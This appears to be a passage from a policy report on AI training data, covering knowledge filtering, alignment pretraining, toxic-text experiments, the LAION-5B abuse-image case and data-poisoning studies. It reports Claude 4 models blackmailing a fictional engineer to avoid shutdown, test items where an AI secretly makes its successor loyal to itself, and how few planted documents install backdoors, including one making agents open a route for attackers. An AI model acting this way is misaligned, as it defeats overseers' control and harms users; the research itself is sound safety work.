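At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model given one seven-thousandth of the training. The token-removal model scored near chance on two medical exams, and its scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering did.

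Rathi and Radford also found that, after the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without starting to refuse ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused medical and ordinary questions at similar rates. The benefit of token removal was unexpected, since a model might seem to need to understand a subject to know when to refuse questions about it. One possible explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer probably couldn't teach it to refuse questions on infectious disease and answer those on neurology.

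A developer may want a version with the removed knowledge, for example for vetted hospitals or laboratories. Rathi and Radford report that filtering achieves most of its effect early, so a developer could train the dual-use material back into a filtered model reasonably efficiently, without starting again. They expect that an attacker would still need quite a lot of compute to do this. The recoveries in the table above that took little compute suggest that the amount depends on how much of the knowledge the attacker needs.

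### Anthropic's experiment and the evidence on larger models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared six kinds of classifier, and trained pairs of models with and without the filter. Filtering lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The post calls this a 33% reduction, because guessing scores 25%:

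$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

That is correct, but the drop is 2.9 percentage points in a model that already knew little about the subject. Scores on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, code and prose did not fall significantly, and the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized, and they did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

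Several teams followed up in 2026, all with models smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. Within that range, filtering has more effect as models grow. Rathi and Radford saw this up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw it from 50 million to 5 billion. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. As those models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins.

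The reason is that an unfiltered model gets better at the hazardous subject as it grows, while a filtered one has less to learn from. Whether this continues in the largest models is unknown. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

The evidence on fine-tuning is more mixed. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, undoing the filter took a smaller share of the original training effort as models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share, but they trained all their models on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

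### Objections to filtering out capabilities

**It removes useful science.** The same virology helps people make vaccines and weapons. The benchmark results are reassuring, but school and college questions don't show what a working virologist would lose. Filtering does appear to harm performance on subjects close to the one removed. When Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical 20% of their corpus, the models' penalty on correct answers rose by 1.2 to 1.4 for medical questions and by 0.3 to 0.5 for biology questions, and hardly changed for general ones. Cybersecurity may be harder still, because people need much the same knowledge to find a weakness whether they want to fix it or exploit it.

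One response is to make the knowledge possible to remove after training. Roland and colleagues added a separate module to the model for each sensitive subject and directed most of what the model learned about that subject into it. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and one training run produced both the full and the restricted versions. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this work and calls filtering "a blunt instrument". It also says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate, and that the company has not used the technique in its production models.

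Dangerous documents are rare, so even a good classifier can remove far more harmless text than harmful text. Suppose one document in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million documents, it would remove 950 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, and miss 50 dangerous ones.

Developers often report a single accuracy figure, the F1 score. It combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged documents that are really dangerous) and recall $R$ (the share of dangerous documents that the classifier flags):

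$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the example, recall is 0.95 but precision is only 0.09, so F1 is about 0.16. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless documents, the same classifier would have an F1 of about 0.97. Chen and colleagues had a related problem with their most accurate classifier, which scored 0.96 on documents that an AI model had written for the test. When they added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

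Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier by removing more data of every kind. Models then lose some ordinary knowledge too, although larger models are less affected by the missing data.

For the largest models, running the filter is probably one of the less demanding parts of data filtering. The compute needed to classify a document doesn't depend on the size of the model that will later train on it. If the filter took 0.83% of training compute for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, running it on the same text would take about 0.08% for a model ten times as large.

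Testing whether the filter worked is expensive, because a clean test requires training a second model without the filter, and a mistake may be discovered only after a long training run. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that such work is rare in public research because of the cost, and that large companies have the money but reveal little. A company could test a filter on smaller models first, but it would have to assume that the results carry over to larger ones.

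**Capable models may work out what is missing**, since a model can sometimes put together a fact that no single document states. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with whether larger models need ever more extensive filtering. They also note that Wallace and colleagues found filtering had been ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. This could be because the model inferred the missing knowledge, the filter was too narrow, or too much got past it. Casper and colleagues interpret the research as showing that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic, which makes it harder to avoid losing useful science.

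**Data filtering can also be used for censorship.** *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, observes that the method used to filter out weapons knowledge can just as well remove a historical event or a political view. A government or company could also tamper with public datasets and affect models without their developers' knowledge. The experiments above do not address this objection. The best protection is probably for outsiders to know what a filter was designed to remove.

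I think the record supports filtering as one layer of protection.

### Five facts needed to judge a filter

A statement that a developer "filtered the data for harmful content" is compatible with almost any of the results above. To judge a filter, a reader would need to know five things:

- **The target.** This includes the neighbouring knowledge that the developer meant to keep. "Biology", "virology" and "documents like these 24,453" are very different targets.
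- **The method.** A reader needs to know whether the filter used a word list or a classifier, whether it removed documents or tokens, where the threshold was, and which parts of the corpus it covered. "Multi-stage filtering" is an accurate name for the system in *Deep Ignorance*, but a reader could easily miss that the blocklist alone decided most of the removals.
- **The share removed.** The developer should give it for each stage of training, in documents or tokens, and name what replaced the removed text. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents published with models often omit the amount, which makes it hard to compare filters that worked with filters that failed.
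- **The error rates.** These should cover both dangerous text that got through and harmless text that the filter dropped, measured on a sample of the real corpus.
- **The test of effect.** The most informative test compares models trained with and without the filter, gives the score for guessing, and repeats the measurement after fine-tuning and with relevant documents in the prompt. It should also cover the neighbouring subjects that the filter was supposed to spare.

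## Text about AI and toxic text: how data affects a model's tendencies

Removing hazardous biology from a corpus limits what a model can do, but it doesn't address tendencies such as deceiving users or going along with harmful requests, which aren't tied to any one subject. Researchers have studied whether toxic text, such as abuse and slurs, or writing about AI systems might encourage these tendencies. Both affect behaviour, though sometimes in the opposite direction from what one would expect.

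### Stories and articles about AI

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie, seize power or resist being switched off, from science fiction to safety research. A model learns to predict this text. When someone tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may predict that the assistant will behave the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions.

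To test how text about AI affects a model's tendencies, researchers compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens, whose data differed mainly in its text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used word lists to remove most discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of robots and other non-human minds, about 9% of the data. For the rest, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. In one set the AI chooses badly, and in the other it chooses well and the text explains why it rejected the alternative.

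The team then gave each model 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own goals. In every question, the misaligned action would help an AI that had goals of its own. The table shows how often the models chose that action on the 2,671 questions for which the team had written matching documents. Every model had the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on about two million conversations and then training on pairs of better and worse answers.

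| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AIs added at the very end | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the very end | 1% | 15% |

"Throughout" means the added documents made up about 1% of all tokens. "At the very end" means 500 million tokens of these documents were added in a short final stage, about 0.09% of the total.

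A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. The scores of 45% and 51% are close to that, and the model trained on ordinary text was also the most influenced by the order of the options. So the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned. There is much stronger evidence that well-behaved examples help and that misaligned examples do harm when they come late.

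The added documents also described the same situations as the questions, which might have made the test too easy. On the other 1,503 questions, for which the team wrote no documents, adding well-behaved examples still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6% before post-training. Adding misaligned examples throughout made no difference on these questions. However, even these questions covered familiar AI safety themes. The added text had little effect on a general personality test. The models were too weak to work as agents, so Tice and colleagues measured which action a model picks from a list rather than what it would do.

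Adding well-behaved examples throughout lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, and adding them later lowered it to 47%. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but adding the examples throughout lowered scores on everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%. The model with misaligned examples throughout scored about the same on that test, at 54%. The drop is therefore probably due to the amount of synthetic text added or the changed order of the data, not the good behaviour in the examples. The team had the resources for only one training run per model, so some of the difference may be chance.

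### Filtering, rewriting and labelling harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the harmful text itself. They used classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data.

An AI model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the harm. A page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. The team turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and turned those dialogues into short moral lessons. It also inserted a marker at random points in harmful text, so that a model trained on it learns to predict the marker near such text. As the model writes, a program can then check how likely the marker is to follow each possible continuation,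 and drop the half where it is most likely.

The team measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. Straight after pretraining, the rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the one with the safety measures. Ordinary safety training then brought every model close to zero, which made the pretraining changes look pointless. But when the team fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, large differences returned:

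| Pretraining data | Compliance after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| All the raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Harm markers also added | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest pages was worse than not filtering at all. Maini and colleagues suspect that a model trained without harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The timing of the markers also mattered. When the team introduced them only during fine-tuning, the compliance rate was about 30%.

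On standard ability tests, the models with the safety measures did about as well as those trained on raw text. It is less clear whether they became overcautious, because the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness but its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding toxic text to a model's training data would make the model easier to correct later. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

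The proposed mechanism concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ as

$$E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. On a flat surface, only two directions can be at right angles, so three evenly spaced concepts each have an overlap of 0.5. In a tiny model with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern's overlap fell as they added more examples of it.

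If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on few toxic examples stores the concept mixed up with others, and suppressing it damages them too. More examples would give toxicity a more distinct direction, which a developer could suppress with less damage to other concepts. The direct evidence for this in the billion-parameter models is modest. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity recognised toxic text only about one percentage point better on average when the training data included 4chan, although the improvement was larger in some parts of the model.

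The effect on behaviour was much larger. These are toxicity scores on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Weak steering of the model trained with 4chan data produced less toxic text than strong steering of the model trained on clean data, and it did less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the toxicity of the steered models began to rise again. Adding toxic data did little to improve the results of fine-tuning on good examples, a standard part of post-training.

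Anyone who downloads the weights can turn off the steering, which leaves them with a more toxic model than one trained on clean data.

### Whether the toxic-text results conflict

Maini and colleagues rewrote or marked harmful data, and Li and colleagues added more of it, but both found that removing it was not the best approach. The most successful models in *Safety Pretraining* still learned from the rewritten or marked material. Both results fit the idea that a model needs examples of harmful text and some way to tell them apart from other text. Maini and colleagues supplied this distinction during pretraining, while Li and colleagues left it to later correction. The two studies also measured different behaviors, and a model that refuses to help with a crime can still write offensive text.

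The experiments on text about AI show a similar pattern. When Tice and colleagues added misaligned examples throughout training, the model was less misaligned after post-training (27%) than the model trained on ordinary text (35%). They suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. But adding such examples only at the end had the opposite effect, and the team has no clear explanation for why timing matters.

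Researchers still disagree about how long corrections last. Maini and colleagues argue that later training only hides unsafe patterns that a model has already learned. If so, a little harmless fine-tuning might make a corrected 4chan model toxic again. Li and colleagues tested adversarial prompts, which under strong steering succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. Their main experiments did not include further fine-tuning after the correction, the test that revealed differences between the models in *Safety Pretraining*.

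Removing dangerous knowledge doesn't seem to cause the same difficulty, at least when the filter works on single tokens. Rathi and Radford think their token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions by recognizing unfamiliar terms. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words in a hostile way, so a model that has seen little of it can't identify it by unfamiliar terms. A developer could therefore reasonably filter out weapons research but keep some abusive text. A rule that treated all "harmful content" as one category would make that choice look inconsistent.

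### How much survives post-training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained with well-behaved examples throughout shrank from about 36 points to 22 after post-training. The second model became slightly more misaligned. Tice and colleagues think this is because their post-training safety data mainly covered misuse and toxic content, while the questions were about deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those behaviours might have narrowed the gap further. Tice and colleagues also didn't use reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily.

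In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study that included reinforcement learning, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the safety training had consisted mostly of chat conversations and did not prepare the models to act on their own with software tools. They believe that when training leaves such a gap, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

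The team further trained a base model on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and AI-written stories about AIs behaving well. After ordinary fine-tuning, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

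This text resembled pretraining data, but the model was trained on it after pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that training on documents can have effects that persist after reinforcement learning, but it does not show that the original pretraining corpus has such effects. The reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would protect a model whose later training rewarded cheating.

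The two teams got different results from fiction. Tice and colleagues tried classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to add a kind AI companion, and saw little benefit. Anthropic's stories did help, perhaps because its models were more capable or because the stories explained the reasons for each decision. Kutasov and colleagues are themselves unsure which features of the stories matter.

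Post-training does not always carry over to new situations. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios close to the blackmail test, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas improved both. Pretraining probably has more influence where post-training does not carry over, but the team did not test this by comparing models pretrained on different corpora.

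### Is pretraining data still worth regulating?

Critics of data rules can argue that post-training now accounts for so much of a model's capability and behaviour that pretraining data is a poor target. Some of the evidence above supports them. Tice and colleagues also gave their questions to OLMo 3 7B, an open model from Ai2 that had more extensive post-training than their own models. It chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, close to the 13% for their best model, though the two models differ in many other ways. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer trained a separate copy of its pretrained model for safety, then transferred what that copy had learned into the final model, steps that even a complete account of the pretraining corpus would not cover.

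The best reply is that people can easily undo post-training by accident. The models in *Safety Pretraining* looked equally safe until the team fine-tuned them on mathematics, and businesses routinely fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes. Tice and colleagues also cite work by Ji and colleagues which suggests that a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior grows with the size of the model and the amount of data. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model near the size of the largest ones, so we don't know whether the same would happen at that scale.

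The objection is more convincing against rules that cover only pretraining. Apertus's developers put instructions into their last pretraining stage, Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added late, and Anthropic added its documents just after pretraining. A developer could move the same text into or out of pretraining without much effect on the model. A rule that covered all training text and required developers to report when they used it would be harder to avoid and more informative.

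### What a description of data can reveal about behaviour

A good description of data selection can show how a developer tried to influence a model's behaviour. It might disclose, for instance, that 1% of the corpus consists of AI-written stories about AI, and what conduct the stories present as admirable. This matters to the public because, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, bad actors could use the same method to promote their own values. A description can also help evaluators decide what to test. If a developer removed nearly all toxic text, evaluators could check whether the model still recognises abuse.

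The amount of a given kind of text poorly predicts its effect. Documents about misaligned AIs lowered the final rate of misaligned choices when they were included throughout training, but raised it when they were added at the end. Small amounts can also matter. Documents about well-behaved AIs added late in training made up about 0.09% of all tokens, so a list of the largest sources could easily omit them.

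Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a "data safety report card" showing how much of the text falls at each harm score and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm appear. This is far more than most developers publish, and it would help people compare datasets. But the corpus containing only pages with a harm score of 0 would get the best card, and the model trained on it complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning than the other models did.

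Real disclosures are usually much less detailed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developer removed duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data, and plans to add filters for individual harms. A reader can reasonably infer from this that Beam is less likely to repeat someone's phone number, but can't predict from it whether Beam will flatter or deceive its users.

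To learn how a type of text affected a model's tendencies, a regulator would need tests of the finished model and any comparisons the developer has made between models trained with and without that text. Such comparisons are affordable at a small scale. Tice and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $35,000 to train from scratch. A large developer could run dozens of these comparisons, but it would still have to show that the results hold for the model it releases.

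## Small amounts of harmful data: LAION-5B and planted documents

In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents that made up about 0.09% of the tokens changed how often a model chose misaligned actions. Much smaller amounts can matter. In 2023 an investigator found about a thousand illegal images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of nearly six billion. In 2025 researchers gave language models a hidden behaviour by planting only 250 documents in their training data.

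### How LAION built and filtered the dataset

LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B in 2022 for training models that work with both images and text. Each of its 5.85 billion entries contained the web address of an image, the text attached to it on the page, and a few scores. The dataset did not include the images, so anyone training on them had to download them from the original sites. Companies had trained similar models on private collections, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) presented the dataset as the first of its size that outsiders could audit. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, trained it on parts of the dataset.

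The LAION team started with about 50 billion images from Common Crawl. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for an image and a text that belong together. If the two lists are the vectors $a$ and $b$, their similarity is

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The team dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the images. This filter only checked whether the text matched the image, so an illegal image with an accurate caption would pass.

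Another classifier scored each image for sexual content and flagged about 3%, or roughly 175 million. The team kept these images and published the scores so that researchers could study them and users could do their own filtering. The team did try to remove illegal images, again using CLIP's numbers. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that harmful images were likely to get through, and recommended the dataset only for academic research.

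### The Stanford investigation

David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms. He could not simply look through LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because viewing or possessing it is a crime in most countries. He instead relied largely on hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from a file, as he explains in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a copy that someone has resized or slightly edited.

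Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so a program can check for matches without anyone viewing the images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where possible. Thiel also used classifiers and similarity searches to find suspected abuse images that were not on the lists, and outside parties verified many of them.

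The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that researchers examined more than 32 million entries in LAION-5B and validated 1,008 images as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), some of which appeared more than once. That is about one image per 5.8 million entries in the full dataset, although the researchers thought the count was a significant underestimate.

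There was some warning before the discovery. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April of that year. 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders discussed whether their datasets might contain such material.

### Withdrawal, cleaning and the models already trained

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, a day before the report came out. LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, although researchers who find a security problem normally tell the organisation responsible first. With earlier notice, LAION would probably have withdrawn the dataset sooner.

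In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It had compared its data with hashes from three sources:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links in total. Some matched more than one list, but at least 1,089 matched only Thiel's hashes. A developer that screened its images against a list of more than two million known items could truthfully report doing so, even though in this case the screening would have removed only 18 links.

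LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead by then. But the number covers only material these organisations already knew about, because an image nobody has reported will not be on a hash list. LAION concluded that current filters were not reliable enough on their own and urged anyone building a dataset from the web to use expert hash lists as well.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models developers had already trained on it. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, an analysis by the child safety group Thorn published by Partnership on AI, gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an example of a model whose well-intentioned builders had such material in their training data. Thiel recommended changes to existing models and to how websites host them, but nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

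The effect of these images on what the models could do is hard to determine. About a thousand pictures among billions may have had little effect, and an image generator can also combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children and from adult pornography. The images were a serious defect regardless, because each one records the abuse of a real child.

### Did openness help?

Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) argue in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that the public knows about this case only because outside researchers could inspect the dataset. A second discovery supports their argument. Human Rights Watch (2024) found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B, and LAION removed the links that Human Rights Watch reported. The photos were lawful, so a list of known abuse images would not have caught them; someone had to search the dataset for a different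 problem.

But the dataset's openness also helped spread the material. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset's images had abuse images too, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that an open dataset is hard to clean or recall when no central authority hosts the data. Publishing a list of the deleted links would have guided people to illegal images, so LAION deleted tens of millions of other entries at the same time. People with old copies can remove everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

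Both arguments are right about LAION-5B, but full publication isn't the only way to allow this kind of check. A child protection organisation could run its hash lists against a private corpus, or a developer could run them itself and report the result. Because LAION-5B was open, Thiel could investigate it without the developer's permission. The advice to use hash lists has become familiar since 2023, but most leading developers still keep their training data private, so an outsider could not repeat Thiel's investigation on it.

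### How many planted documents it takes

Data poisoning means planting documents in a model's training data to make it behave in a way its developer did not intend. The result is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests miss it. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Large models therefore looked fairly safe, because an attacker would have to plant 10 billion tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion.

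In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's data. In the main runs, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

The hidden behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The team measured it with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was clearly damaged. The backdoor did not work reliably at any model size with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every size.

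The number of planted documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiment, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

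They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Another likely reason is that the trigger rarely appears in ordinary text, so adding more of that text does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Further training on clean data did slowly weaken the language-switching behaviour.

Gibberish is easy to notice and does limited harm, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

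### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on data that contained planted documents, then used clean post-training, including reinforcement learning, to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The hidden behaviour was to issue a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine. The table shows how often the finished agents did this at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt, across the model sizes and triggers the team tried:

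| Planted documents | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0% to 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% to 21% |
| 0.1% of the corpus | 2% to 93% |

The last row covers the more effective of two kinds of document. Although 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish, they had no effect here. The first three rows come from single training runs and vary too much to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for a behaviour like this. At a 0.1% share, the attack worked better on larger models. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests and the clean one 58.3%, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

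*Agentic Backdoors* does not settle whether larger models are generally more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the largest models kept less than 15%. Later training may overwrite a mild preference more easily than a response to a rare trigger.

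Graf and colleagues also estimated the chance that text an outsider tries to add to someone else's web page would reach a training corpus. For a randomly chosen page, the chance was about 0.13%, because many pages don't accept such text and curation removes most of what is added. Ordinary quality filters therefore give some protection, although the estimate covers only one route into the corpus.

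Fine-tuning experiments provide more evidence that the number of planted examples matters. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, *SilentCall* (2026) found that no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when they made up about half the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The training loss, which developers watch for signs of trouble, showed no sign of the backdoors.

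### Why totals miss these defects

The 250 documents in the gibberish experiments contained about 1,680 tokens each. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, their share would be

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{10^{13}}=4.2\times10^{-8},$$

or 0.0000042%. Nobody has tested whether 250 would be enough in a corpus that large, since the biggest in the experiments had 260 billion tokens. But even 100 times as many documents would make up only 0.00042%.

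| Harmful items | Whole dataset | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,008 confirmed abuse images | 5.85 billion entries | 1 in 5.8 million |
| 250 planted documents | 260 billion tokens | 1 in 620,000 |
| 250 planted documents | 10 trillion tokens | 1 in 24 million |

None of these items would appear even if a developer published the exact size of its corpus and listed every source that made up at least 0.1% of it. There would have to be about 24,000 times as many of them to reach 0.1% of the larger corpus. Random samples, which China's rules rely on, would usually miss them too.

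Measures of average quality have the same weakness. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse models predict clean text when part of their training data is corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and how long it trains. If $a$ were 1, cutting the share from 1% to 0.0000042% would make the damage about 240,000 times smaller. The team had to use larger shares than studies of backdoors do, because it was measuring overall damage. A backdoor can work without making the model noticeably worse at anything else.

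Searching for the planted items directly is also difficult. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested detection methods on 100 planted examples among 5,040 harmless ones, or about 2%, a far higher share than in any row of the table above. Most of the methods found none, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. For image datasets, *TraceGuard* (2026) reports better results against 19 kinds of attack, but its filter also removes harmless data and an attacker can adapt to it. A filter that catches only 90% of planted documents still has some value, because it forces an attacker to plant ten times as many.

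### Records that would help

If a harmful item is too rare to find from totals or samples, a developer needs records it can search once someone knows what to look for. LAION happened to have such a record. In early 2023, after researchers warned about poisoning, it computed hashes of all its images to stop anyone from swapping in false ones. A year later it used the same hashes to find links to abuse images without opening any of them.

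For text, the equivalent is a record of where each document came from, when the developer collected it, and which models trained on it. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the origin of pretraining data as part of an agent's security. Knowing the origin would not prevent every attack, because harmful text can appear on a respectable site. But if someone later identifies planted documents, the developer could find out which of its models were trained on them. Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, since the attacker has to act first and the defender can inspect the data afterwards. That advantage depends on the developer keeping the data or a searchable record of it.

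Screening records need similar detail. The EU's public template has a field on illegal content, but a developer's statement that it screened for such content would not show whether it used the hash list that found 18 links or the one that found 1,129. A regulator would need to know the names and dates of the lists, the number of matches, how many items the developer could not check, and what the developer did about models already trained on the matches.

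Developers should also keep a log of reports from outsiders and of their own responses. About eight months passed between the first forum posts about abuse images in LAION-5B and the dataset's withdrawal. A log would show whether anyone responsible had received those warnings and whether they had checked them.

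## The EU's public summary of training content

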